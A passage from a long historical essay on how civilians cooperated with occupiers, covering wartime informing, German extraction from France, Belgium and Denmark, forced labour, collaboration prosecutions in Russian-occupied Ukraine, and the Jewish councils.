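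The letters also had less to do with the largest arrests than people often assume. For the Paris round-up of July 1942, the police relied on registration cards. Denunciation became more important once people had left their registered addresses and gone into hiding. Kalyvas expects most accusations under full control to be false, but this does not apply here because the Germans and Vichy persecuted Jews for their ancestry, not for helping an armed rival. There were therefore still people to find where the resistance had no power, and the police could check an accusation against a card index.

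### Tips in Iraq and surveys in Afghanistan

The American army in Iraq counted the tips it received, and the political scientists Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro obtained some of these counts after the military declassified them. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), they found that Iraqis gave fewer tips after coalition forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. These counts are better evidence about informing than any count of killings. The finding suggests that people's willingness to inform depends on what each side has recently done to them as well as on who controls the area.

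More tips do not necessarily provide more useful information. One American officer in Iraq said that of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out. Another complained of chasing men who had merely stolen the informant's cow or married the girl he wanted. Iraqis could also pass on names at less risk than Greek villagers, and some handed lists to soldiers at a checkpoint and drove away.

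Because tips in Afghanistan remained secret, Jason Lyall, Yuki Shiraito and Kosuke Imai studied informing there through a survey experiment. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015) reports the responses of about 2,700 people in 100 villages to questions about a programme in which ISAF, the NATO-led force, recruited local informants. Ethnicity influenced both what people thought of informing and how much retaliation they expected, especially among Tajiks. The danger of informing, which Kalyvas derives from territorial control, therefore also seems to depend on who informs on whom. However, the survey recorded only what people said about informing, and some of them may have worried about who would see their answers.

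An earlier survey experiment by Lyall, Graeme Blair and Imai (2013) covered Pashtun areas where the Taliban were strong. People harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, but people harmed by the Taliban did not support ISAF any more than before. Yet in Iraq, tips rose after insurgents killed civilians. These results could both hold if some people inform on one side without supporting the other. For example, a man who dislikes the foreign soldiers might still tell them where to find his brother's killer.

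## Industry and labour in occupied Western Europe

Germany got far more out of western Europe by buying than by looting. In the summer of 1940 its army carried off weapons, machines and raw materials, but it could take those stocks only once. The Germans needed factories to keep producing wire, trucks and concrete, so they placed orders and paid for them, mostly with money from the occupied countries. They also controlled the supply of coal and metal, and a firm that stood idle risked losing its machines and workers to Germany.

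### Occupation payments

Under the armistice, France had to pay for the German troops on its soil. The Germans set the charge at 400 million francs a day, about a third of France's daily output in 1939 and far more than the troops cost. French negotiators noted that with so much money the Germans could buy the whole of France. The Germans could also buy cheaply, because they had fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half.

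*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) traces where the money for German orders came from. Suppose the German navy orders a million francs' worth of concrete from a builder in Brest. The Banque de France, the central bank, lends the French government a million francs and credits it to a German account. The navy pays the builder from that account, and he deposits the money in his bank. To keep the extra million from pushing up prices, the government sells the builder's bank a bond and uses the proceeds to repay the Banque de France. The French government now owes the builder's bank for the navy's concrete. Vichy officials called this arrangement the circuit.

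Over the occupation, Vichy covered about 30 percent of its spending with taxes and 36 percent with borrowing, and created new money for the rest. It froze wages, rationed goods and pressed banks to buy its short-term bonds, which grew from a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90 percent by the end of 1943. By one estimate, wages had risen 60 percent by 1944 and official prices 150 percent, so an hour's pay bought about a third less, even for someone who never used the black market.

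Vichy could have let inflation reduce what the Germans were able to buy. Its finance ministers refused because inflation would also have ruined French bondholders. One minister, Pierre Cathala, called the defence of the franc a national duty. The governor of the Banque de France said that on purely financial grounds he would soon have demanded an end to the payments, but he didn't because he was convinced that France and Germany had to be reconciled.

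The table gives the payments each year, including the credit that France extended to Germany for its exports.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages are somewhat too high because official GDP leaves out the large black market, but the payments also exclude everything the Germans seized without compensation. At first the Germans could not spend all the money, and in May 1941 they lowered the daily charge to 300 million francs. Once the war in Russia became prolonged, they spent the money quickly, and in December 1942 they raised the charge to 500 million.

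Adjusted for inflation, France's payments to Germany during the occupation came to 111 percent of French output in 1939. The reparations Germany paid between 1923 and 1931, which Germans considered ruinous, came to 83 percent of one year's German output, and Germany borrowed more abroad in those years than it paid.

### Why firms accepted German orders

Many French factories had no work in the summer of 1940. The French army had stopped buying, the British blockade had cut off overseas customers, and for many products Germany was the only market left. A German contract also brought an allocation of scarce raw materials, and the Germans paid well. Lemmes (2008) writes in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* that large companies often made their own deals with German firms and asked Vichy to approve them afterwards.

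The Germans could also threaten to cut off a reluctant firm's raw materials, requisition its machines, send its workers to Germany, fine it or close it. They could arrest its managers too, although they very rarely deported them to prisons or camps in Germany. Vichy encouraged firms to cooperate because it hoped to trade industrial help for political concessions, so a hesitant manager could tell himself that he was following his own government's policy.

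By the spring of 1944, about a third of French industrial production was for Germany, and about half in the northern zone. After the war, some businessmen claimed that they had accepted German orders without carrying them out. This may be true of individual firms, but French industry as a whole completed more than 60 percent of some 10 billion marks' worth of orders. Many of the unfilled orders came late in the war, when factories were short of power and Allied bombing was stopping the trains.

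According to *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* (2008), Dutch industrial output did not decline until after 1941, and the first year and a half of the occupation was the industry's best period in a decade. German orders had ended the slump, so manufacturers in 1941 had a strong commercial incentive to keep accepting them.

### The choices of French construction firms

Lemmes studied construction, which accounted for up to half of the work French industry did for the Germans. The main German client was the Organisation Todt, which built bunkers, submarine bases and the Atlantic Wall, the line of fortifications along the coast. German projects provided about 50 percent of the construction industry's turnover in 1942 and 80 percent in the first half of 1944. At least 1,000 to 1,500 French firms worked on them. France had only about 3,000 public works companies, the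 kind most suited to such projects.

Campenon Bernard's subsidiaries had been extending the harbour at Brest since 1935 when the German navy took over the site. The company could leave and probably lose its equipment, or stay and work for the Germans. French navy officials wanted it to stay, and it did. It became a subcontractor of Julius Berger, a German firm it had worked with before the war, and later Berger's partner in a consortium that worked on the submarine base at Bordeaux. The threat of requisition explains why it stayed in Brest, but not why it entered the partnership in Bordeaux. Lemmes found that firms with valuable skills, such as Campenon Bernard, could turn down German offers or choose among them without serious consequences.

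Some construction companies, such as Fougerolle and Hersent, survived the occupation with few German orders, though they had to cut back their activity heavily. This was easier before 1942, when builders could still find French customers, especially in the south. Later the Germans forced most French building sites to close.

At the other extreme, some firms existed only because of the occupation. The number of public works companies was almost 20 percent higher in March 1945 than in 1939. Some of the new companies had no machines or expertise and just recruited workers and hired them out to the Organisation Todt.

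Sainrapt et Brice is the company historians most often cite as an economic collaborationist. German work made up 40 percent of its turnover, less than at many other builders. After the war, that share looked less bad than the firm's contracts inside Germany and the invention that its head, Louis-Pierre Brice, had tested with the German navy. Brice had long admired Germany and its technology, but his firm seems to have started working for the navy partly because it feared losing its equipment. A lasting connection with Europe's strongest economy would also have been good business if Germany won.

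Lemmes concludes that economic collaborationism was as rare as real resistance and that the great majority of firms accommodated themselves to the occupation. He did not count motives, and he relies on the agreement of other historians for the claim that both extremes were rare. His evidence on how firms behaved is much better. Most had some choice about how much to work for the Germans, and nearly all could influence how they did that work. German supervision was loose enough that a builder could work slowly, divert materials to a French site or hide young men from the labour draft, but he could also mistreat his workers.

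Jacques Foccart, later a close adviser to de Gaulle, was still doing business with the Organisation Todt when he began to organise a resistance network in the autumn of 1943. By then a German contract had become a liability for anyone who expected an Allied victory. Many firms kept theirs anyway, because the Germans could still confiscate their equipment, which the firms would need to rebuild France.

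### The Galopin doctrine in Belgium

Belgian industrialists agreed on a common policy instead of leaving each firm to decide. Before the government fled Brussels in May 1940, it gave a vague mandate to Alexandre Galopin, head of the Société Générale, a holding company that controlled almost half of Belgium's iron and steel production. He formed a committee of businessmen, which decided that Belgian factories should work for Germany within limits. Nefors, in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, says the committee justified this as the "policy of the lesser evil", and that the exiled government in London approved of it until 1942.

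Galopin's case rested on food and labour. Belgium relied on imported grain, which the British blockade had cut off, as Hobson (2025) notes in *Norway, Belgium, and Soviet Grain 1940-1941*. If the factories exported to Germany, Germany might send food. The Germans had deported unemployed Belgians in the First World War, and Galopin hoped that men with jobs at home would be safe.

The committee set several limits in the summer of 1940. Firms were not to make arms or ammunition, which Belgian law forbade them to sell to an enemy. They were not to expand their plant or move into new products. Exports to Germany should come to about 6 billion Belgian francs a year, the estimated cost of the food imports the country needed.

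According to Gillingham (1974), in *The Baron de Launoit*, the committee was revising these limits within a year. A study it commissioned in June 1941 recommended roughly doubling the export target and substantially loosened the definition of arms. By then it was clear that Germany would not send food in return. The target also left out more than half of what Belgian firms were making for the Germans, because German agencies in Belgium and northern France bought those goods locally. Total output for Germany was 1.07 billion marks in 1941 (about 13 billion francs at the official rate), rising to 1.26 billion marks in 1943.

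Even the ban on making weapons was partly symbolic. Nefors reports that Galopin openly admitted that crude steel could be as useful to the enemy as shells in a total war, but he had to set a limit somewhere, and he thought that making weapons would offend the workers' sense of honour. When the arms manufacturer FN at Herstal refused to work, the Germans appointed their own administrator. Steelmakers kept rolling steel, although Belgian firms generally delayed orders for semi-military goods on purpose.

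The policy was easier to follow in heavy industry, where a few holding companies could support one another. Textile manufacturers were often small and very short of raw materials, and the official who distributed the materials was a Nazi sympathiser. A mill owner who refused an army order for cloth might get no wool.

The economist Fernand Baudhuin, who had attended many of the committee's meetings, defended the policy in 1945. Gillingham rejects this defence, pointing out that Belgians grew almost everything they ate during the occupation, and that Baudhuin had argued in August 1939 that the country could feed itself in an emergency by ploughing up pasture. Fear of hunger may still explain the decision of 1940, since nobody could be sure of that harvest, but it can't explain the decision to double the target after the food had failed to arrive.

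Gillingham argues that production cannot have protected workers from deportation. His stronger argument is that until late 1943 the Germans who placed the orders had no authority over the labour draft, and they repeatedly told Belgian negotiators that they could not promise to exempt anyone. He also argues from the fact that production and deportations rose together until the end of 1943. This doesn't prove his claim, because growing German demand could have pushed both up, and the Germans might have taken even more men from idle factories.

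In his view, the committee mainly wanted to keep Belgian industry competitive and in the same hands, whoever won the war. Its advice in late 1943 supports this view. Its researchers recommended that firms stop taking German contracts, because the contracts might embarrass the firms' owners at the liberation and leave them with goods they couldn't sell elsewhere. Flemish collaborationists murdered Galopin in February 1944, before the liberation.

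### Danish farm exports

Before the war, about half of Denmark's exports went to Britain, chiefly butter and bacon, and Danish farmers lost that market the day Germany invaded. Germany bought the food instead, at prices that Danish and German officials negotiated and farmers generally found attractive. The Danish central bank paid the exporters in kroner and recorded the sum as a German debt. By 1945 Germany owed the bank roughly 8 billion kroner, including the bank's advances to the German army in Denmark. Germany never repaid most of this debt.

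Rough estimates suggest that Denmark supplied about a tenth of the butter and meat that Germans ate in the later years of the war, although its population was a twentieth of Germany's. Danes still had some of the best rations in occupied Europe. Danish farmers did not face the problem Galopin had with steel, because nobody thought of butter as a weapon, even though German soldiers and munitions workers needed food. The Germans probably obtained more by paying these farmers than they could have by sending soldiers to search the barns and larders of four million people.

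### From volunteers to compulsory labour

Germany also needed workers at home to replace the men it had sent to the front. It put almost a million French prisoners of war to work on farms and in factories. In France about a million people were unemployed in the autumn of 1940. German recruiters offered them higher wages than they could earn at home, but by September 1941 only 48,567 French civilians were working in Germany, according to figures collected by the historian Ulrich Herbert and cited by Occhino and colleagues.

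After the defeat outside Moscow, Hitler put Fritz Sauckel in charge of finding foreign labour, and in the spring of 1942 Sauckel demanded another 150,000 skilled workers from France. Pierre Laval, hoping to avoid a draft, proposed an exchange called the *relève*, under which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three workers who went. Hitler agreed to return 50,000 prisoners. Laval announced the exchange by radio on 22 June and hinted at dreadful consequences if workers did not come forward.

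The offer put workers in a painful position, because those who stayed at home could be keeping farmers' sons in prison camps. Most stayed at home anyway. On 4 September Vichy made men aged 18 to 50 and unmarried women aged 21 to 35 liable for compulsory work. In November there were still only 134,518 French civilians in Germany, fewer than the number of extra workers Sauckel had demanded in the spring.

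On 16 February 1943 Vichy set up the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), or compulsory labour service. It called up men born in 1920, 1921 and 1922 for two years. French officials kept the lists, and French policemen looked for those who failed to report.

| French people working in Germany | September 1941 | November 1942 | Autumn 1943 | August 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian workers | 48,567 | 134,518 | 649,000 | 654,782 |
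| Prisoners of war | 952,000 | 931,000 | 739,000 | 599,967 |

The number of French civilians working in Germany grew almost fivefold in the year after November 1942. Some of the increase may have been prisoners of war, whom the Germans began to reclassify as civilian workers in 1943. Even so, compulsion brought in several times as many people as wages and the exchange of prisoners had. By the autumn of 1943 about a tenth of the French labour force was working in Germany.

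### Where the draft broke down

The civilian total then barely grew, rising by fewer than 6,000 between the autumn of 1943 and August 1944, although Sauckel wanted far more workers.

Historians commonly estimate that about 200,000 Frenchmen evaded the STO, the compulsory labour service that sent workers to Germany. Most hid on farms, lived on false papers or found an employer who would not report them. Local studies suggest that no more than a fifth or a quarter joined the *maquis*, the armed bands in the woods and hills, which would be 40,000 to 50,000 men at most. A few instead joined the Milice, Vichy's paramilitary force. The draft therefore gave the resistance many of its recruits, but most evaders were trying to avoid being sent to Germany and did not go on to fight.

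Others avoided the STO draft by working for the Germans in France. Jobs with the Organisation Todt, which was building the Atlantic Wall, protected men from deportation, and Lemmes notes that many young men looked for work on its sites for this reason. He writes that French workers often refused to work *in* Germany but were willing to work *for* it.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, also had an interest in stopping the draft, because each skilled worker Sauckel took from a French factory left one fewer to fill Speer's orders there. Speer exempted selected factories, so their workers could stay in France. His policy and the evasion both helped stop the number of French workers in Germany from growing, and it is difficult to say which mattered more.

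Orders and wages had given most people a reason to cooperate without leaving home. The STO removed that reason for the young men it called up, and gave families, employers and some policemen a reason to break the law to help them. In the Polish and Soviet territories, the Germans relied much more on manhunts to find workers and had never offered most people such terms. According to Gillingham, even Hitler eventually saw that continued dragnets in western Europe would destroy public order.

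### Whether conquest pays

In 1910 the English writer Norman Angell argued that conquering a modern economy could not pay, because its wealth depended on credit and trade that an invasion would destroy. Later writers added that nationalism had made modern populations too difficult to rule. The American political scientist Peter Liberman disputes both arguments in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He argues that industrial societies produce far more than their people need to survive, so a conqueror can take more. They are also easier to coerce, because people in cities depend on wages, power stations and food deliveries that an occupier can control, and a central administration can collect taxes for him. Conquest can therefore pay if the conqueror is ruthless enough to deter resistance.

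The French payments are good evidence for Liberman's argument. The historian Alan Milward estimated that the occupied countries together gave Germany revenue equal to 40 percent of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that France provided 42 percent of that. The French share was therefore equal to about a sixth of Germany's domestic tax revenue. Extraction also required few officials. The military government of Belgium and northern France never had more than a thousand.

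Liberman attributes the fall in western Europe's output to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance. The case of Belgian steel supports this explanation. Steel production depended heavily on coal and iron ore, but the Germans sent about a fifth of Belgium's coal elsewhere and gave France priority for ore from Lorraine. Even full cooperation from Galopin's committee could not have made up for these shortages.

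But Germany could not have kept taking payments from France at this rate for long. French industrial production fell to its lowest level of the twentieth century, and savings that might have paid for new machines went into government bonds. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments cost France the equivalent of a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. The published version of their paper, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), describes its estimates of the burden as a lower bound. Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes their conclusion that France probably suffered the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

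Liberman's case also depends on which costs one counts. Germany clearly gained more from France than it spent on the short campaign of 1940 and an occupation that needed few Germans. But it also had to defend France against Britain and later the United States. From 1942 the largest construction project in France was the Atlantic Wall, so a good part of what French builders supplied went into holding France.

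## Papers, schools and wages in Russian-occupied Ukraine

French ministries went on paying pensions and running schools throughout the German occupation. In the parts of Ukraine that Russia has held since 2022, Russian agencies have taken over both tasks, so anyone who wants a pension, a prescription or a school place has to deal with the occupier. In autumn 2022 Russia declared the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions part of its territory, though it did not hold all of them. The UN General Assembly condemned the annexation.

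More than half of the pre-war population fled, according to the publisher's summary of *Occupation*, a book on Russian rule by the political scientist David Lewis (2025). The summary adds that most of those who remained were hostile to the occupiers and that only a few people openly collaborated. Lewis could not visit the territory. Bowie explains in *Collaboration and oppression*, a review of the book, that Lewis worked from published documents, social media and interviews with exiled residents. UN human rights monitors have also had no access and mostly interview people who have left. These people can describe what officials demanded of them, but they are a poor guide to the opinions of neighbours who stayed.

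### Passports

After the annexation, Russia treated Ukrainians who did not take its citizenship as foreigners. A decree of April 2023 gave them until 1 July 2024 to become Russian citizens or "legalise" their presence. Those who did neither faced deportation. Russia later moved the deadline twice, finally to 10 September 2025.

Meanwhile the authorities reserved more and more services for holders of Russian passports. *Forced displacement from territory of Ukraine occupied by the Russian Federation* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), lists healthcare, pensions, humanitarian aid, jobs, property ownership, bank accounts and insurance. In another OHCHR report, people who had recently left said that those without Russian citizenship had trouble even receiving a salary or paying for electricity.

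A villager may be able to help a rival army in secret, but refusing a passport is much harder to hide. A diabetic who refuses one still has to visit a clinic every month for insulin, and the clerk there can see which documents he holds, so the authorities can find him without an informer. He might be willing to give up his bank account or his car insurance, but the passport rule also puts his medicine at risk.

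Access to services may not have been enough to persuade everyone to take Russian citizenship. Many people who left in the months before the first deadline told OHCHR that the threat of deportation was one of their main reasons. OHCHR assessed that most residents without Russian citizenship had left by December 2025.

Holding a Russian passport is therefore weak evidence of loyalty. A 21-year-old man from the Zaporizhzhia region took one in 2023 so that he could move around. Officials then told him to register for military service, and he fled. Russia treats men aged 18 to 30 who hold its passport as liable for conscription, although international law forbids an occupier from forcing local people into its army. Russia publishes no figures for the occupied regions, but documents suggest that it has conscripted thousands of residents.

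Under laws adopted in 2024, officials post a notice on a home that looks abandoned, and the owner has 30 days to appear in person and register it. In practice, only owners with a Russian passport can do so. Owners who fled can return only through Sheremetyevo airport in Moscow, where border guards search their phones. The guards turned away one renovator because he had only 171 contacts, which they considered suspiciously few for his trade.

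OHCHR has counted notices on more than 38,000 homes, over 13,700 of them in Mariupol. It has also counted at least 6,156 homes that officials have registered as abandoned. A law of December 2025 lets the authorities take over such homes without a court decision and lease them to police, civil servants or local residents. Human Rights Watch called for an end to the seizures in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Human Rights Watch condemns Russia's unlawful property seizures in occupied Ukraine*. A family that moves into one of these homes could lose it if Ukraine regained control, so it has a reason to want Russia to stay.

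### Schools

Since the 2022–23 school year, schools in the occupied territory have taught the Russian curriculum in Russian, with lessons that justify the war. Parents who keep their children out of these schools risk fines and referral to the police and child guardianship authorities, who can threaten their parental rights. Officials have searched children's phones for Ukrainian school apps. A man whose family left the Kherson region in July 2025 told UN monitors that the authorities had threatened to take his children away.

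The occupation authorities claim that about 85,000 children from occupied areas attended summer camps in 2025, according to *The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine publishes a report*, a notice on a Ukrainian government website. Russia added "patriotic education" to the camps that year. The figure comes from a party to the war that wants to look popular, and even if correct, it doesn't show what the children or their parents thought.

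Ukraine's own rules make it harder for some of these families to leave. The country does not recognise secondary schooling from Russian-run schools, so a teenager who leaves may have no valid school certificate. Identity papers can also cause trouble. When an 18-year-old who had fled conscription reached a Ukrainian embassy in January 2025, a guard told him he was a Russian citizen and should go away.

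### Contracts and salaries

In 2022 the occupiers pressed civil servants and employees of state enterprises to sign contracts with Russian institutions. Those who refused risked detention as well as the loss of their wages. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, staff had to sign with the Russian state company Rosatom or leave. Of 16 employees whom OHCHR interviewed, 13 said the Russians had detained them for refusing, and at least 8 had suffered torture or ill-treatment. These 16 were not a random sample, but their colleagues would have heard about such cases.

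By the end of 2025, Ukraine, a party to the war, had counted 21,188 education workers, 13,774 medical workers and 6,500 local government employees who had left occupied territory. The Ukrainian state company Enerhoatom counted 5,318 from the nuclear plant, about half of its pre-war workforce of roughly 11,000. Without pre-war staff totals for the schools and hospitals, it is impossible to calculate what share of teachers or doctors stayed. The figures also do not separate people who refused to work for Russia from people who fled the shelling.

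### Detention

OHCHR has documented that the occupiers expelled 104 people, including teachers, medical workers, officials and clergy. The occupiers forced some of them to walk across the front line despite the landmines. One school principal resigned rather than teach the Russian curriculum, and in April 2024 armed men took him and his wife and drove them to the Georgian border.

Others spent months or years in custody. Most of the 215 released civilian detainees the UN office had interviewed since June 2023 described severe beatings, electric shocks or mock executions, according to Ukrinform's *Civilian detainees face torture in Russian-occupied Ukraine*.

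Russian-controlled courts also punish people for expressing opinions. UN monitors found 12 criminal convictions and 1,876 fines under laws on discrediting the army, showing banned symbols and similar offences. Most were in places where court records are public. In a separate treason case in August 2025, a court sentenced a woman to 15 years in prison for painting "Mykhailivka is Ukraine" on a wall in her street.

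These numbers are small compared with a population of millions, though they are certainly incomplete. A few punishments can frighten many people if they don't know who might report them. According to Global Issues' *UN report details 'climate of fear' in Russian occupied areas of Ukraine* (2024), a UN report of March 2024 found that the occupiers encouraged people to inform on one another, which left them afraid of their friends and neighbours.

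### Kherson

Russian troops took Kherson, a city of about 280,000 people, in the first days of March 2022. At first they left the local administration in place. The mayor, Ihor Kolykhaiev, stayed and kept city services running under the Ukrainian flag while residents demonstrated in the main square. In late April the Russians replaced him with their own appointee, and in June they arrested him. Volodymyr Saldo, who had been mayor until 2012, became head of the Russian administration for the region.

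In July that administration announced that it could deport people who disobeyed it. Some residents managed to stay without working for it. One teacher in the Kherson region gave up her post in 2022 to avoid teaching the Russian curriculum. She left the part of the region that Russia still held only in 2025, because her son could no longer safely attend Ukrainian classes online.

People in the city informed for both sides. Some sent Russian troop positions to a Ukrainian government chatbot, and others gave the Russians the names of veterans and activists. Neither side has much reason to publish a count of its informants. Working for the Russians was dangerous even while they held the city. In June a car bomb killed Dmytro Savluchenko, an official in the Russian administration. The Ukrainian army was also close enough that anyone who took a Russian contract might be held accountable for it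 within months.

Russia's army withdrew across the Dnipro river in November, and Ukrainian troops entered the city on the 11th. Many of the most prominent collaborators had already left with the Russians. By Ukrainian estimates, about 80,000 people remained. The police and the security service then began to look for collaborators, with some help from residents, while Russian guns shelled the city from the other bank.

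Prosecutors charged one woman who had worked in the penal enforcement service with taking a post as "senior inspector" in a Russian-run body. She said she had kept doing her old job under Ukrainian law, had received no clear instructions and had later resigned. When she learned that she was wanted, she travelled to Kyiv, where a court put her in detention. In December 2025 another Kyiv court acquitted her because prosecutors had not proved that the Russian body existed in May 2022 or that she had worked for it.

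Acquittals of this kind are rare. In April 2025 a court in Uzhhorod, in the far west of Ukraine, applied the collaboration law to the person who had headed Kherson's fire and rescue unit under the Russians. That November a court in Kherson applied it to a deputy chief physician.

### What Article 111-1 forbids

Ukraine's parliament added Article 111-1, "Collaborative activity", to the criminal code on 3 March 2022, and it took effect on 15 March. Russia already held Kherson by then, but most of the conduct the law punishes came later. The Dutch, by contrast, made membership of the NSB a crime only after the war. Penalties under the Ukrainian law range from a fine to life imprisonment, according to *Відповідальність за колабораціонізм в Україні 2026* (2026), a guide to the law from the Ukrainian news outlet Факти ICTV.

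The table uses counts that Deputat, Syniuk and Demura (2026) compiled from the Ukrainian court register in *Four Years of "Prevention"*, a study for the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA.

| Part | What it forbids | Judgments, March 2022 to December 2025 | Judgments in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publicly denying Russia's aggression or calling for cooperation with Russia | 541 | 24 |
| 2 | Holding a non-managerial post in an occupation authority | 340 | 13 |
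| 3 | Spreading propaganda in schools or helping to bring in Russian standards | 182 | 88 |
| 4 | Giving resources to Russian forces or doing business with the occupier | 284 | 127 |
| 5 | Holding a managerial post, or organising an illegal vote | 924 | 473 |
| 6 | Political or media activity in cooperation with Russia | 66 | 35 |
| 7 | Serving in the occupier's police, courts or armed units | 765 | 382 |
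| 8 | Acts by such people that cause deaths or other grave harm | 1 | 1 |
| | Total | 3,103 | 1,143 |

The total is approximate. Global Rights Compliance's *Judicial practice on collaboration cases* found 3,131 judgments by the end of September 2025, three months earlier. Ukrainian prosecutors recorded 3,207 offences under the article in 2023 but only 1,714 in 2025. The minor offences in Parts 1 and 2 fell from 709 to 64, so most of the remaining cases concern serious charges. Courts convicted 1,115 people in 2025, according to official figures in UNN's *Combating collaboration*, and have acquitted 11 since the law took effect.

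Most people convicted of holding posts were tried in their absence. In 2025 the accused took part in only 56 of the 473 cases under Part 5, and courts held 47 of those 56 without bail. Under Part 7, the accused took part in 28 of 382 cases. Many of the absent defendants had presumably gone to Russia or were still in occupied territory, so Ukraine cannot imprison them. The people who serve prison terms are therefore mainly those who stayed, some of whom may have stayed because they did not think they had done anything wrong.

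### Firefighters and foresters

Some cases under the law leave little doubt. When Russian forces occupied Snihurivka, a town north of Kherson, a policeman gave them the pistol he had received for the town's defence and urged his colleagues to surrender theirs, according to the Ukrainian Prosecutor General's Office.

Firefighters are harder to classify. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupier require people to do work that supplies the population with public services, food, shelter, transport and healthcare. Yet Deputat and colleagues found that in 2025 Ukrainian courts convicted rescuers, drivers, dispatchers and others from fire units in at least 11 cases. They also found at least 25 cases against managers of public utilities and three against healthcare managers.

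*Ukraine harshly punishes collaborators*, a Ukrainian magazine article by Kovalenko, reports that Ukrainian courts convicted 625 people of collaboration in the six months to May 2025, and that the UN considered that 51 of them, about one in twelve, should have been acquitted. UN monitors therefore did not object to most of the convictions. For the next six months, they identified at least 21 people whom courts had convicted for work that an occupier may lawfully require. Convictions can also affect people who are never tried. A firefighter in occupied Melitopol who hears of one may resign, or may decide that he has no future if Ukraine retakes the city.

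The Supreme Court has largely supported a strict reading of the law, in which voluntarily taking a post is enough to convict and judges need not examine what the person did in it. In one forestry case a "director" got twelve years under Part 7, while in another a "senior forester" got six under Part 5, and neither court explained its choice of charge. Judges have also treated a salary as evidence that someone worked willingly, and failure to leave as evidence of intent to harm Ukraine. Inferring intent from failure to leave is especially weak for anyone who stayed after late 2022, when the front-line crossings closed and the way out ran through Russia.

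In December 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a forester's conviction but accepted that people under occupation may work for a living. It told judges to consider the post, the nature and purpose of the work, and whether the person controlled others or restricted their rights. A dissenting judge objected that such a broad reading of the law left people to choose between "poverty and hunger, or long-term imprisonment in the event of de-occupation". Two days later, in another case, the court held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused acted voluntarily.

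### Why the law has not changed

Ukraine's lawmakers meant the article to deter people from staffing a Russian administration in places Russia had taken or might take. The Germans' use of the Dutch and Belgian ministries shows that this was a serious argument. But Ukraine threatened its officials with prison only after parts of the country had fallen. For people who could not leave, the threat may have come too late to affect anything except whether they welcomed Ukraine's return.

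Some Ukrainian officials accept part of the criticism. Oleksandr Zhyla, a senior prosecutor who oversees these cases, told Kovalenko that rescuers who put out fires in people's homes do not harm the state, but that serving Russian military units is different. He would also distinguish handing out humanitarian aid from demanding that people take Russian citizenship in return for it.

Members of parliament have registered at least eight bills to amend the article, but parliament had passed none as of April 2026. Deputat and colleagues attribute this to a lack of agreement and a reluctance to change the law while the fighting continues. They want parliament to exempt work that keeps people alive, define coercion in a way that allows for the general fear under occupation, and decriminalise the least serious offences.

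Lawmakers have begun to discuss who may stand for election. Magyar Hírlap's *Erősen korlátoznák, ki indulhat az ukrán választásokon* (2026) reports that under a plan MP Tamila Taseva presented in February 2026, candidates would have to declare any work for the occupation authorities, and a court could find that they had hidden it. Taseva said the definition of cooperation must separate people who were trying to survive from those who knowingly worked against the Ukrainian state.

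## The Jewish councils and the argument from the lesser evil

The Germans ordered Jews to form councils, each called a *Judenrat*, to run communities and ghettos on the Germans' behalf. At first the councils counted people, shared out food and supplied labourers. Later the Germans made many of them draw up lists and gather people for deportation. A Ukrainian who refuses a Russian contract can lose his wages, his home or his liberty, but from 1941 the Germans meant to kill the council leaders and their whole communities. Deák writes that Jews acted under an "irrevocable death sentence", whereas for other occupied peoples collaboration was largely a personal decision.

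### How the Germans set up the councils

Three weeks after the invasion of Poland, Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the German Security Police, ordered his commanders to set up a council of up to 24 men in each of the country's Jewish communities, made up as far as possible of rabbis and other leaders (Heydrich, 1939, *Instructions by Reinhard Heydrich on Policy and Operations Concerning Jews*). The councils would be "fully responsible, in the literal sense of the word" for carrying out German orders on time, and he threatened severe punishment for sabotage. Their first tasks were to count the Jews in their area by age, sex and occupation and to house those whom the Germans expelled from the countryside. Heydrich also mentioned a secret "final aim", which in 1939 probably meant expulsion. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Councils*, local German officials began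 creating ghettos before their government had decided to murder all of Europe's Jews.

Hans Frank, who governed central Poland for Germany, decreed that each community should elect its council, according to the text in JTA's *(Signed) Governor-General Frank*. In practice, SS officers sometimes named the nearest rabbi as chairman and told him to produce a list of members almost immediately, according to The New York Review of Books's 1973 review of *Judenrat*, the historian Isaiah Trunk's study of the eastern councils. In one small town near Vilna, nobody volunteered, so the community drew lots. The Germans routinely shot men who refused to serve.

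German demands on the councils grew by stages. The councils first had to supply forced labourers, then decide who would get enough of the shrinking rations to stay alive, and then fill the first transports for what the Germans called "resettlement". The councils usually gave up the old, the sick and the younger children first. The larger councils had their own police and thousands of employees, whom they could often protect for a while. Some people could also buy protection. In Horodenka, in eastern Galicia, an exemption card cost a hundred dollars, which the poor and the refugees did not have.

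What the leaders knew differed from place to place. The historian Doron Rabinovici argues that those in Vienna learned of systematic extermination only in October 1942. An essay on his book in The New York Review of Books replies that they knew much earlier that deportation meant death.

### Łódź, Warsaw, Vilna, Minsk and Amsterdam

Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Germans put in charge of the Łódź council in October 1939, turned a ghetto of about 160,000 people into a complex of workshops for the German army. He hoped the Germans would spare people whose work they needed. In September 1942 the Germans demanded children under ten, people over 65 and the sick. Rumkowski told a crowd of parents to give up their children, saying that otherwise the Germans would take the young adults as well. Within days the Germans had taken more than 15,000 people to the killing centre at Chełmno.

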